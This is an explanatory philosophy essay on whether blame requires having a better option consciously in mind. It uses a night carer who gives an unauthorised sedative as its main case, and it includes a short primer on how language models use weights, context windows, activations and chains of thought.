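# Occurrent and Dispositional Awareness of Options in Humans and Language Models

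## What is the difference between having an option in mind and merely knowing of it?

A person has occurrent awareness of an option when she is consciously thinking of it. She has dispositional awareness of it when she believes it is available to her but is not thinking of it, much as a sleeping geographer still believes that Paris is in France. Moral philosophers need both terms because they disagree about when a person can be blamed for acting wrongly. Some hold that she must have been thinking of a better option as she acted, while others hold that it is enough for her to have known of one. The terms may also be useful for describing language models, which often supply a fact when asked for it but leave it out of a task where it is relevant.

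The disagreement about blame is part of a larger debate about when a person is morally responsible for what she did, in the sense that she can deserve praise or blame for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions. The control condition requires that she acted with enough freedom, and the epistemic condition requires that she knew, believed or was aware of the right things. Someone who knocks a stranger over because she was shoved fails the control condition. Someone who serves a guest poisoned soup, with no reason to suspect the poison, fails the epistemic condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers used to think that the control condition was the interesting one and the epistemic condition was fairly simple, but about twenty years of argument have overturned that assumption.

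### What a person must be aware of

A night carer is alone on duty in a residential home. At three in the morning, an agitated elderly resident keeps trying to climb out of bed. He may fall if she leaves him, but other residents need her, so she cannot sit with him until morning. She gives him a sedative that no doctor has authorised. She could have rung the duty doctor, who would have told her what to do.

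The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four candidates for what the carer must have been aware of to deserve blame. One is the act itself. If a colleague had put the sedative in a bottle marked "paracetamol", the carer would not know that she was sedating anyone, and it would be odd to blame her for it unless she was at fault for the mistake.

It seems she must also be aware of the act's moral significance, but philosophers disagree about what this requires. On one view, she must believe that what she is doing is wrong, which is called *de dicto* awareness. On another, she only needs to be aware of the features that make the act wrong, whether or not she thinks of it as wrong. This is called *de re* awareness, and here it means knowing that she is drugging a man without authority and at some risk to him.

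Philosophers also disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a consequence to be to blame for it. Suppose the drug leaves the resident unsteady and he breaks a hip on the way to the bathroom. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas have held that she is to blame for the broken hip only if she believed that an outcome of just that kind might follow. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, among others, require only the more general belief that he might come to harm.

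The remaining candidate, awareness of alternatives, is the one that concerns the telephone call. An alternative, or option, is another course of action open to the person, and in cases like this a permissible one. The philosopher Neil Levy wrote in 2011 that people who choose and act may not need real alternatives but "do need epistemic access to a range of alternatives". On his account, a person is blameworthy only if she believed other courses were available and understood what was significant about them.

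Carolina Sartorio disagrees. She builds on a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969, in which a man does wrong for his own reasons, unaware that someone would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to be to blame. In Sartorio's version, the wrongdoer knows that he could not have done otherwise. She argues that he can still be to blame, as long as that belief does not interfere with his deliberation. On that reasoning, a carer who believed the telephone line was dead, but who would have gone straight to the medicine cabinet anyway, could not use the dead line as an excuse. Sartorio's argument does not cover the ordinary case in which the thought of another option would have changed the person's mind.

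The four requirements are less separate than they look in the list. A carer who does not see that she could ring the doctor may think giving the sedative is the least bad thing she can do, since she can neither leave the resident nor stay with him. The gap in her beliefs about her options has then led to a gap in her beliefs about right and wrong.

Being aware of something requires less than knowing it. Gideon Rosen makes the case with a poisoner called Dorfman, who puts arsenic in his wife's tea and kills her. Dorfman bought the arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar in its place, so he was not justified in believing that the powder was genuine. Strictly speaking, he did not know what he was giving her, but nobody would think him less guilty for that. For this reason, recent writers on the epistemic condition tend to treat awareness as true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia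 of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. In the loose sense that matters for blame, a person "knows of" an option if they correctly believe that it is there.

### In mind, in memory, or within reach

A person can hold a belief without thinking about it. A lecturer in the Gifford Lectures said he had believed for many years, on his teachers' authority, that Rome was founded in 753 BC, though he was not thinking of the date all that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom thinks about them. He holds the belief occurrently when it comes to mind and dispositionally the rest of the time. A common picture treats memory as a warehouse, where a dispositional belief is an item in storage that becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it for use in reasoning or planning.

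A dispositional statement describes what would happen under certain conditions. It is true of a sleeping runner that she runs a six-minute mile, and of dry salt that it dissolves in water, because each would do so under the right conditions. Likewise, the carer has a dispositional belief about the duty doctor if the belief would come to mind under suitable conditions, so whether she has it depends on which conditions count as suitable. If any reminder counted, however heavy-handed, she would be aware of almost everything that anyone had ever told her.

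In a 1994 paper, "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe", reprinted in *Rational Belief* (2015), the philosopher Robert Audi also distinguished dispositional beliefs, which a person already has, from dispositions to believe, which are a readiness to form beliefs she does not yet have. A dispositional belief involves "accessibility of a proposition by a retrieval process that draws on memory", as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book. With a disposition to believe, the person can get to the proposition only by forming the belief. For example, most people have never considered whether 7,312 is greater than 46, but would agree at once if somebody raised it. Without Audi's distinction, we would have to say that they had believed it all along, as well as infinitely many similar things.

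Audi also has to distinguish a disposition to believe from the mere capacity to form a belief, since a person has the capacity to believe nearly anything she might one day learn. He answers that someone with a disposition to believe already has the basis for the belief and need only think of the proposition to believe it. The reviewer thinks this point is valuable but needs more work.

### Four versions of the carer

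In each of the following cases, the carer does the same thing and understands that the drug is a sedative, that nobody has authorised it and that it carries some risk. The cases differ only in her awareness of the option to make the telephone call.

- Case A: she is thinking of the call as she opens the medicine cabinet. She considers it, decides against it and gives the sedative.
- Case B: the call does not cross her mind. She has rung the duty doctor on other nights, though, and if a colleague had asked her what else she could do, she would have mentioned it at once.
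- Case C: her manager told her about the duty doctor at induction, two years ago, and she has never had occasion to ring. A general question would get nothing out of her. Someone would have to put the induction sheet in front of her before she said, "Oh yes, they did tell me that."
- Case D: nobody ever told her. She does know that a doctor has to authorise sedatives, that residents fall ill at night as well as by day, and that there is a list of numbers beside the telephone. If she asked herself whether there was a doctor she could ring, she would conclude that there must be.

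Case A is occurrent awareness and case B is plain dispositional awareness. Case C is harder to classify. By Audi's test, the carer still has a dispositional belief, because the induction sheet triggers a memory. But according to the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some stored beliefs are easier to access than others, and different prompts bring them back differently. Hers is so hard to access that she has almost forgotten it. Psychologists have found that people who can no longer recall word pairs they once memorised may still relearn those pairs faster. A carer in that position would retain a trace of the information but would have to learn about the doctor again from the induction sheet, whereas the carer in case C remembers. It might be difficult to tell from the outside which had happened.

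In case D the carer has, on Audi's account, no belief about the call at all. She has a disposition to believe, because the grounds are already in her possession and the question alone would lead her to the answer. Remove the grounds, so that she would have to go through the office files or telephone another home to find out, and all that remains is the capacity to learn. Not everyone would describe case D as Audi does. Daniel Dennett has suggested that a person may believe a thing implicitly, without having it stored anywhere, if she could swiftly derive it from what she has stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets thereby believes that there are fewer than eleven. Whether the carer believes in case D that she could ring a doctor would then depend on how quickly she could work it out, and since quickness is a matter of degree, no sharp line separates what she implicitly believes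 from what she could merely infer. (Some philosophers call implicit beliefs "dispositional" as well, which causes confusion. Here a dispositional belief is always one that the person already holds.)

All four cases deliberately leave out ignorance for which the person is to blame, since such ignorance may not excuse her. In *The Epistemic Condition*, Miller imagines a bookkeeper whose work helps to conceal his employer's human trafficking. If he has never seen any sign of it, he seems blameless. If he has noticed suspicious entries and pushed the thought away, he is plausibly to blame, although he never learned the truth. Philosophers call this blame derivative because it rests on something the person was already to blame for, whereas direct blame does not depend on anything earlier. To rule out derivative blame, the carer should have attended her induction, paid attention and done everything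 her job required. Any blame must then be for what she did that night and her state of mind when she did it.

Everyone in the debate agrees that case A meets the epistemic condition, but philosophers disagree about case B. Zimmerman and Rosen require occurrent belief, while Ishtiyaque Haji and Rik Peels accept dispositional belief. Levy took the strict view in 2011 and a more permissive one by 2014. Those who hold a capacity view do not require a belief. They ask whether the person should and could have been aware, which allows for blame in case C and perhaps in case D. Most of these writers, however, have mainly asked whether the wrongdoer must be thinking that her act is wrong, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to the thought that she could have picked up the telephone.

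### The parts of a language model

Philosophers writing about belief used to treat machines as a side issue, because a thermostat or a chess computer seemed to have beliefs only in a borrowed sense or on a very undemanding theory of belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, language models make that position harder to maintain if their internal processes are complex enough to count as representing the world. Making progress on whether they have beliefs therefore requires some idea of what those processes are.

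A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. After "The doctor's number is beside the", it might give "telephone" 40 per cent, "door" 15 per cent, and so on through the vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A long answer takes many hundreds of these steps.

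The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. A large model has billions or more. They start out random. During training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. Further training gets the model to answer questions and follow instructions. The weights, which hold whatever the model has retained from training, then stay the same from one conversation to the next unless the developers train the model again.

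The knowledge isn't stored as sentences, so nobody can look through the weights and find a line about duty doctors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, some philosophers have suggested that networks of this general type represent things without a language-like structure. The same entry has an older example of Dennett's that makes the idea less strange. A chess program nearly always brings its queen out early, though its code contains no such rule. The habit results from many other instructions working together.

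The context window is the text a model can draw on while it produces its next word. It usually holds standing instructions from the company that offers the chatbot, everything the user has typed so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the model's earlier replies. Its size is limited, although the largest can now hold several novels. When a chatbot appears to remember a user from last week, it is usually because the software saved notes and put them back into the context window.

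Activations are the temporary values that the model computes on the way from the text to the next word. For each word in the context window, the model computes a long list of numbers and revises it in successive stages, each time mixing in information from the surrounding words. The word "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan, though the weights are identical in both. The weights are roughly like the formulas in a spreadsheet, which stay the same between uses. The context window is like the figures the user types in, and the activations are like the intermediate results, which change whenever the figures do.

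A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out as text before it gives its answer. Asked for 17 times 24, a model may write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68 before answering 408. A person can read these steps, unlike the model's activations, though they need not record everything the model computed. Each step joins the context window once it is written, so the model can use 340 and 68 when it computes the final sum.

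## Why hold that the option must be in mind when the person acts?

The strict view starts from the ordinary thought that people don't choose between options they aren't thinking of. In case B, the carer knows about the duty doctor but isn't thinking of him as she opens the medicine cabinet, so he has no more influence on her than if she had never heard of him. She isn't choosing whether to ring him. If it would be unfair to blame someone who had no means of knowing about the doctor, it may seem just as unfair to blame someone who knew about him but wasn't thinking of him.

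### What Levy required in 2011

In *Hard Luck* (2011), Neil Levy argued that nobody is ever free or morally responsible, because what people do depends too much on luck. In a chapter on the epistemic condition, he requires that a person believed she had alternatives. Thirty pages later he requires occurrent awareness, but there he means her awareness that she is doing wrong.

Someone who combines these requirements gets a further one, that the alternative must itself be consciously in mind. A person might be thinking that her act is wrong while believing only in the background, the way people hold beliefs about historical dates, that she could do something else. She would meet both of Levy's requirements but not the combined one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Andrew Bailey's review of *Hard Luck* both report Levy's condition on alternatives, but neither attributes to him the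 claim that the alternatives must be occurrently in mind. It is safer to treat that claim as one his arguments might support than as one he made.

An argument by Levy gives this view some support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2009 that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could do by explicit reasoning, and wrote that in such reasoning "we cannot deliberately guide our behavior by reasons of which we are unaware". The same seems to hold for options, since a person can weigh only the courses of action she has thought of. However carefully the carer compared sedating the man with leaving him alone, she would not be considering the call. In case B, asking herself what else she could do would have brought the call to mind. But on Levy's account, we could expect her to ask only if she saw some reason to.

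Levy's *Hard Luck* treats awareness as part of control, not as a separate condition. In Levy's example, a grandfather gives a girl peanut butter without knowing, through no fault of his own, that she is allergic to it. Levy argues that he has no control over the allergic reaction, because controlling it would require knowing about the allergy. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that the grandfather does control serving the peanut butter, which he does freely and knowingly. Given the allergy, serving it is wrong. If he isn't to blame for that, the explanation must be that he didn't know it was wrong, not that he lacked control.

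By Montminy's reasoning, the carer also controls what she does, because she measures the dose and gives it to the man freely, knowing what it is. But she doesn't seem to control whether she sedates him *rather than* ringing the doctor, and for Levy this is the control that counts. In a footnote that Bailey quotes, Levy says that a person who is not responsible for doing one thing rather than another is not morally responsible at all. Elsewhere he describes direct responsibility as responsibility for "a choice between options of conflicting moral valence", meaning options that differ in how right or wrong they are. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between sedating the man and ringing the doctor without thinking of both.

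Bailey isn't convinced that responsibility has to be comparative. Perhaps "Jones did A rather than B" means only that Jones did A and did not do B. On that reading, the carer sedated the man rather than ringing the doctor, whether or not the call crossed her mind. A person may also deserve blame for what she did without deserving blame for doing it instead of something else.

### Zimmerman's argument

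Michael Zimmerman had argued for the strict view more directly in 1997. His subject was the belief that one is doing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the argument in full, and it comes to four premises:

1. If a belief is not in a person's mind, she cannot intend to heed it, and she cannot intend not to heed it.
2. If she has no such intention, she cannot deliberately act on the belief or deliberately act despite it.
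3. If she does neither, the belief plays no part in the reason for which she acts.
4. She is culpable for the act only if her belief that it is wrong plays a part in the reason for which she does it.

Together they imply that a person is culpable only if she is consciously thinking that what she does is wrong.

Suppose a man opens a letter delivered to him by mistake. He believes that reading other people's letters is wrong, but he is so curious about the handwriting that the belief doesn't come to mind. By Zimmerman's reasoning, he has not defied his conscience, because defying it would require him to notice it. The words "or deliberately act despite it" in the second premise allow a belief to play a part in someone's reason even when she acts against it, provided she does so knowingly. Without them, the argument would excuse the person who sees that she is doing wrong and carries on, and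 Zimmerman thinks that she is the clearest case of someone who is to blame.

He allows one exception, for wrongs that people commit deliberately but out of habit. A carer who had given unauthorised sedatives every night for a year could not excuse herself by saying she no longer thought about it.

### The same argument about the telephone call

Zimmerman's premises need a small change before they apply to options. A belief that an act is wrong counts against the act, so a person can heed it or ignore it. The thought "I could ring the doctor" doesn't count for or against anything by itself, but the person can take up the option or pass it up.

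With that change, the opening premise is that a carer who isn't thinking of the call can intend neither to make it nor to pass it up. This seems true, and it may be easier to accept than the original. Someone with a general intention to do the right thing might, in a sense, be heeding moral beliefs she isn't thinking of, but she can't decide against a call that hasn't occurred to her.

Without an intention about the call, she also does not seem to deliberately choose giving the sedative over ringing. She gives it instead of ringing only in the sense that she gives it instead of singing to the man or waking his daughter, and we wouldn't say that she had decided against those.

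Her reason for giving the sedative is that the man may fall and the other residents need her. The doctor isn't part of that reason, which suggests that her belief about calling the doctor isn't either. Zimmerman's critics answer that beliefs can contribute to a person's reasons without coming to mind. If that is true of beliefs about wrongness, it should also be true of beliefs about options, so this premise is no stronger or weaker for the call than it was for wrongness.

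The last premise is less plausible when rewritten for options. It then holds that a person is culpable only if her belief about the alternative plays a part in the reason for which she acts. Suppose a hotel guest finds a wallet in the lift and pockets the cash, consciously thinking that this is stealing. It never occurs to him that he could hand the wallet in at reception. He is surely to blame, and Zimmerman's original argument is consistent with that, because the guest acted despite believing that he was doing wrong. The rewritten premise implies that he is not culpable, because he hadn't thought of handing the wallet in.

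A defender of the rewritten premise could answer that the guest did have an alternative in mind, namely leaving the wallet where it was. Anyone who thinks "I shouldn't do this" presumably thinks that she could refrain, and it would be strange to think an act wrong, all things considered, while thinking that everything else one could do would be worse. So the thought that an act is wrong usually brings to mind *some* alternative, though not necessarily a specific one, like going to reception.

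The carer's case is different because refraining also looks bad to her. If she hasn't thought of calling the doctor and believes the sedative is the least bad course, Zimmerman's original argument already excuses her, without a separate premise about options. But suppose she thinks, as she measures the dose, that she ought to leave the man unsedated and risk a fall. The original argument then allows us to blame her, even though she hasn't thought of calling the doctor. For Zimmerman's purposes, then, whether she thinks of the call matters only when it affects whether she thinks she is doing wrong.

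### Acting against one's own judgement

Gideon Rosen drew a more drastic conclusion in 2004, writing that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act". Original responsibility is his term for what others call direct responsibility. An akratic act is one that a person does while consciously believing that, all things considered, she should not do it. She must also know the relevant facts and know that the act is wrong.

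Even the carer in case A may not meet this standard. She thinks of the call and decides against it, so she was aware of the option. But suppose she decided against it because she thought the doctor would only tell her to use her own judgement, and that giving the sedative was right on balance. Then she acted on her judgement, however poor it was, and Rosen would say that she acted in ignorance. On his view, she would be directly to blame only if she thought she ought to ring and still thought so while she gave the sedative.

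People often judge that they ought to do one thing, lose confidence when the time comes, and persuade themselves that what they would rather do is at least as reasonable. Rosen calls this ordinary weakness of will and contrasts it with akrasia, in which the person still believes she ought to act otherwise. The carer might leave the bedside meaning to ring and convince herself, before she gets to the telephone, that the doctor will be annoyed and that half a dose can't hurt. An observer would see the same thing in either case, and the carer herself might not be able to say the next day which it had been. Rosen therefore concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that anyone is blameworthy, not that hardly anyone is.

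The standard also excuses some people who know they are behaving badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosen counts a person as ignorant if she recognises that her act is morally wrong but thinks that self-interest sometimes outweighs morality. A swindler who thinks "this is wrong, but I'd be a fool not to do it" is acting in line with his own judgement, so on Rosen's view he isn't directly to blame for the swindle.

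Rosen allows derivative blame. In an example from *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009), Jekyll takes a pill that makes him berserk and is to blame for the damage he then does. But the earlier choice has to meet the same standard, and often it won't. *Tracing Culpable Ignorance* (Peels 2011) gives the case of Sir Arthur Coningham, the British air commander who ordered an attack on three German ships in the Bay of Lübeck on 3 May 1945, not knowing that the Germans had filled them with about 10,000 concentration camp survivors. An estimated 7,800 of them died. Suppose he should have made more inquiries. If he didn't because he believed he had no need to, then he was ignorant at that point too, and we have to look for a still earlier fault that explains this ignorance. The search ends only if we reach a moment when he knew he ought to find out more and chose not to.

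If such moments are rare, then most people who do wrong are not to blame for it. Zimmerman and Levy think they are, because people seldom judge that they ought to take some precaution against ignorance and then knowingly neglect it. Levy cites empirical research in support. Peels disagrees. He points out that students often neglect to prepare for exams and police officers to gather all the evidence, and he thinks they often do so against their better judgement. He argues that a duty to find something out is easier to neglect because the person doesn't foresee what she will end up not knowing or what harm she will do as a result.

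He also argues that an akratic act somewhere in a long history of negligence may be quite likely, even if any particular act is unlikely to be akratic. Suppose that only one blameworthy act in twenty is akratic, and that the rest come from ignorance that results from an earlier blameworthy act. Then the chance of tracing back two steps without reaching an akratic act is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. After fourteen steps it is less than half. But this argument helps only where there is such a history, and the carer has none.

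All of these writers can accept that the carer acted wrongly. In Rosen's notes for *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), the sceptic can accept that much of what we do is wrong, because whether an act was wrong is a separate question from whether the person is to blame for it. A manager could accept the strict view and still insist that staff must never give unauthorised sedatives.

In *Hard Luck* (2011), Levy went further than Zimmerman or Rosen and also excused akratic wrongdoers. He argued that when people act against their own judgement, either their self-control has been overwhelmed or they have had bad luck at the moment of choice. So he would not have blamed the carer even if she had been thinking of the call and believed she ought to make it. By 2014 he had dropped the demand for occurrent awareness. Zimmerman (2022) still maintains that a person is blameworthy only if, at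 some time in the history of what she did, she knew she was doing wrong.

### Blame without a belief in alternatives

Carolina Sartorio objects to any requirement that a person be aware of alternatives to be blameworthy. If someone can be to blame while believing that he has no alternative, it can't matter whether an alternative was consciously in his mind or only in his memory.

Sartorio's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail, develops the kind of case that Frankfurt devised. Jones wants revenge on Smith and sets out to shoot him. A neuroscientist is ready to make Jones shoot if he falters. Before the shot, Jones finds out about the neuroscientist and comes to believe that he has no alternative to shooting Smith. He still shoots Smith out of revenge, making the choice "completely on his own", as Sartorio puts it, and just as he would have if he had known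 nothing of the neuroscientist. She thinks that he may well be to blame, because on her view it is enough that he is aware of acting for morally reproachable reasons.

Most people will probably agree with her about Jones. Those who want to keep the requirement can question whether the case is possible, since it is odd to deliberate about doing something that you believe you will do whatever you decide. If Jones made up his mind before finding out that he had only one option, he decided while believing that he could do otherwise, so the requirement is met at the moment that counts. If he found out first, he had to choose while believing that only one course was open to him. But people sometimes act for a reason without comparing it with anything else, and a man set on revenge might do so.

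A better reply is that Jones does have an alternative, though a very small one, and may be aware of it. He can't prevent the shooting, but he can hold back and leave the neuroscientist to force him. Then he would not be shooting Smith for his own reasons. If Jones realises this, his case doesn't show that someone can be to blame while believing he has no alternative.

This reply is weak because it seems strange for Jones's guilt to depend on his knowing of an alternative that would not have saved Smith. The reply also wouldn't help anyone who wants to excuse the carer, because such a slight alternative is nearly always available. Even when the call hasn't crossed her mind, she must realise that she could shut the medicine cabinet and walk away.

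But Sartorio's argument applies only to people whose beliefs about their alternatives make no difference to their deliberation. Philosophers often draw a similar distinction between acting *from* ignorance and merely acting *in* ignorance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*). Someone acts from ignorance if she would have acted differently had she known better, and merely in ignorance if she would have acted the same way. Philosophers usually assume that only acting from ignorance can excuse. On that assumption, a carer who would have sedated the man anyway can't excuse herself by pointing out that the call didn't occur to her. The strict view is much more plausible for a carer who would have called instead if she had thought of it.

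## Is it enough that the person would or could have thought of it?

The strict view excuses the carer in case B, who knows about the duty doctor but isn't thinking of him, as long as she believes the sedative is the least bad course and would otherwise have rung. Many philosophers find this too lenient and have offered two alternatives. On the dispositional view, which Ishtiyaque Haji and Rik Peels hold, a person can be to blame because of what she already believes, even if she isn't thinking about it. On the capacity view, she can be to blame even without the belief, provided that she should and could have realised what she didn't.

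### Believing something without thinking of it

In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Kevin Timpe describes a husband who is normally attentive and truthful. One day, in a hurry, he tells his wife something he knows is false. He knows it is wrong to lie to her, and he would have realized he was doing wrong if he had stopped to think. Timpe still holds him responsible for the lie. Zimmerman's exception for habitual wrongdoing doesn't cover the husband, because the lie is out of character.

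Zimmerman argued that a belief has no part in a person's reason for acting unless she has it in mind. His critics deny this, and everyday examples seem to support them. A woman cycling to work turns left because the road ahead is closed. She learned about the closure on Monday and hasn't thought about it since, but if a friend asked why she turned, she would correctly give it as her reason. People rely on beliefs like this all day, and they couldn't even cross a kitchen if they had to bring each one to mind first.

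The cyclist example shows that a background belief can be part of someone's reason for acting, but not that every background belief is. Her belief about the road explains her turn, whereas the husband's belief that lying is wrong doesn't explain his lie. His belief may still have affected him, perhaps by making him look away as he spoke or choose words close to the truth, and then it would be fair to say that he lied despite knowing better. But if it had no effect on him, Zimmerman can accept everything his critics say about the cyclist and still excuse the husband.

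Another objection is that the strict view makes blame too easy to escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several writers, including Timpe and Alexander Guerrero, have argued that a person could shield herself from blame by not thinking about whether her act was wrong. Defenders of the strict view have a partial reply, because someone who avoids a thought on purpose must have some idea of what she is avoiding, and her blame for the act can derive from her decision to avoid the thought. The objection is stronger when a person never made such a decision, since it is odd that she should be less open to blame the less she thinks about right and wrong.

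Cases of forgetting support the dispositional view. A babysitter knows that the infant in her care is allergic to a certain food, forgets, and feeds it to the infant. Peels and the legal philosopher Douglas Husak have both discussed such cases, and according to the encyclopedia, the babysitter seems blameworthy unless she has some excuse. A sudden illness might excuse her, but saying that she wasn't thinking about the allergy doesn't seem to, because that only describes what she did wrong.

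This case doesn't fit well with the defence of background beliefs. The cyclist's belief influenced her turn, but the babysitter's belief can't have influenced her, because she would have put the spoon down if it had. Anyone who blames the babysitter has to give up the idea that a belief must play a part in a person's reason for acting, and explain in some other way why her belief matters. The natural explanation is that she could have used it. But people can also use information they have never put together into a belief, so this explanation may extend blame beyond what a person believes.

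### Forgetting an option

Timpe's husband and the babysitter both lose sight of what is wrong with what they are doing, whereas the carer in case B loses sight of something else she could do. A person can tell a lie despite believing that lying is wrong, because the belief is about the act she performs. It is less clear that she can pass over an option she isn't thinking of. The strict view is right that the carer can't have decided against the call. She left it out only in the way a walker misses a turning she has taken many times.

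Background beliefs about options do sometimes affect how people act. A traveller may set off without booking a hotel because she knows that her sister lives near the station, even if she doesn't think of her sister. Other options stay out of mind because the person has already dealt with them. A commuter who decided years ago against the motorway doesn't reconsider it each morning, but he still takes the old road *rather than* the motorway. If the carer had once resolved never to ring the doctor because he had been rude to her, her failure to think of him tonight would reflect that decision, and we could fairly blame her for it. In case B she made no such decision, and her belief about the doctor has no effect on what she does, just as the babysitter's belief about the allergy had none.

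The worry about escaping blame applies to options too, and perhaps to more people. A person can often see the features that make an act wrong, such as that the man is frightened or that the bottle isn't labeled with his name, but there may be nothing in the room to suggest a better option. If failing to think of alternatives were always an excuse, it would excuse many hurried and unimaginative people. But when nothing in the room suggests the alternative, it is also less reasonable to expect someone to think of it, and an excuse seems more deserved.

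In a variant of the babysitter's story, she remembers the allergy, but a neighbour gives the child a biscuit and his lips begin to swell. She drives him to the hospital without thinking of the adrenaline injector that the parents had shown her in the kitchen drawer that afternoon. Driving to a hospital is sensible, so if she is at fault, it is only for failing to think of the injector. The parents would find it hard not to blame her, though they would make some allowance for panic. They had shown her the injector so that she would think of it in this situation. Their complaint is more that she should have been able to call on that knowledge when it mattered than that she had it.

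Zimmerman has argued that people are not to blame for leaving out options in this way. Randolph Clarke discusses Zimmerman's example in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*. Sam walks past a department store, unaware that the next person through the door will be its millionth customer and win a large prize. He could have gone in and won, but his wife shouldn't blame him for not winning. According to Zimmerman, this is because Sam lacked "enhanced control". A person has enhanced control over something only if she can do it or not do it, and is aware that she can. If direct responsibility requires enhanced control, nobody is directly responsible for failing to do something she didn't realise she could do.

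Clarke instead thinks that Sam isn't to blame because he had no evidence of a prize, so it wasn't reasonable to expect him to realise that he was missing it. In Clarke's revised version, Sam and his wife have read about the prize in the morning paper, which said that the store would put a sign in the window when it was one customer short of a million. Sam sees the sign but doesn't connect it with the prize, and walks on. He is no more aware that he could win than in the original case, but Clarke thinks that his wife now "might have a beef with him".

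Both explanations fit the original story, so we have to use the revised story to decide between them. A reader who shares Clarke's reaction has some reason to think that blame doesn't require awareness of the option. But a wife annoyed at losing a prize may not be blaming her husband *morally*, since he never owed it to her. The example would be more convincing with higher stakes. If the sign had shown where to find a missing child whose picture Sam had seen in that morning's paper, his failure to make the connection would look much worse.

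### Should have and could have

Clarke's Sam has the pieces of a belief but never assembles it, so he is closer to the carer in case D than to the one in case B. Clarke can blame him because he doesn't think that the epistemic condition requires an actual belief. He gives three other examples:

- Ann is driving to a friend's house on an unfamiliar route. She is sober and within the speed limit, but she has just solved a problem at work and is thinking about it. She misses a stop sign and hits another car, killing a passenger.
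- Bob's eight-year-old son asks to walk the dog alone. Bob asks where he will go, reminds him to clean up after the dog and lets him. He doesn't think of the times when the dog has behaved aggressively. It escapes and bites a neighbour and her dog.
- Carol always means to turn off her hot plate after breakfast. One morning she forgets, and the fire destroys the apartment and her roommates' belongings.

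None of them realises that they are doing anything wrong, and none of them is in that state because of an earlier wrong that they knew to be one. Clarke thinks they may still be directly to blame if they were able to do the right thing and were also capable of noticing, remembering or thinking of what they missed, in circumstances where we could reasonably expect it of them. His case rests less on the examples than on the ordinary assumption that people often have these capacities without using them. Carol remembers the hot plate on other mornings, and forgetting it once doesn't show that she was incapable of remembering it, just as one missed catch doesn't show that a fielder can't catch.

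This leaves room for excuses. If Ann had just had a stroke, she might have lost the capacity to notice stop signs. If an overgrown shrub had hidden the sign, she couldn't have noticed that particular one. If a meteorite had exploded in front of her, she might still have been capable of noticing the sign, but it would be unreasonable to expect her to. Clarke denies that every explanation of a lapse is an excuse. Something caused Carol to forget, but what causes someone not to do something need not *prevent* her from doing it.

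Clarke also thinks that Ann might be to blame for missing the sign without being to blame for her ignorance. The strict writers assume that ignorance excuses unless the person is culpable for it, but Clarke points out that we can blame someone for what he did in anger without blaming him for being angry. Zimmerman replies that ignorance is different, because an angry person can know that he is acting wrongly, while someone acting from ignorance of that fact can't. Clarke answers that the same is true of any ignorance, since nobody can act from ignorance that Paris is in France while knowing that it is. So the difference is real, but it doesn't show that a person must be aware of acting wrongly to be to blame.

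George Sher, another capacity theorist, whose *Who Knew?* (2009) Clarke acknowledges as an influence, asks whether the person failed to meet a standard that applied to her, and also requires that the failure originate in her own attitudes, dispositions and traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Clarke does not require this. The two accounts can therefore give different verdicts when a lapse reflects nothing about the person. Suppose Carol is careful by temperament and forgot the hot plate through a momentary glitch that could have happened to anyone. Clarke can still blame her, while Sher would first ask whether the glitch came from anything in her character or outlook.

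Samuel Murray (2017) focused more on attention. He proposed "norms of vigilance", which are norms for how much effort people should put into paying attention. They require more than being in the right state of mind but less than gathering information. For example, a driver ought to keep watching the road but has no duty to get out and inspect it. Fernando Rudy-Hiller defended a capacity view in 2017 but had turned against it by 2019, when he argued in *Give People a Break* that capacity theorists hadn't shown that well-meaning people control their slips.

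The choice between the dispositional view and the capacity view matters most for the carer in cases C and D. In case C she still has a belief about the duty doctor, though only the induction sheet would bring it to mind, so she could be blameworthy on a dispositional view that accepted any stored belief. A capacity theorist would ask whether she could reasonably have been expected to remember it, and might well excuse her. In case D she has no such belief, so she is not blameworthy on the dispositional view, but she had every reason to wonder whether a doctor was on call. She may therefore be more blameworthy on the capacity view than the carer in case C, who was told about the doctor and almost forgot. That seems defensible, because a moment's thought would have led the carer in case D to phone, but not the carer in case C.

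### Is remembering up to her?

In 2017, Neil Levy objected that whether someone recalls or notices something is "a chance occurrence", because people don't control the capacities involved. By then he no longer required occurrent awareness, but he still thought the capacity view was too demanding. He argued that if chance determines whether Carol thinks of the hot plate, we can't reasonably demand that she think of it. He also argued that she isn't free, in the relevant sense, to turn it off, because she can't reason her way to doing so unless she is already thinking about the hot plate.

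Clarke answers that such capacities are powers that belong to the person, not just things that might happen to her, and that when she fails to use them, the failure is hers. He also argues that Ann *could* have stopped rationally, because she could have noticed the sign and then stopped for that reason. Levy objects that she had no way of reasoning herself into paying attention. Clarke replies that she was capable of realising that she needed to attend and of responding to that.

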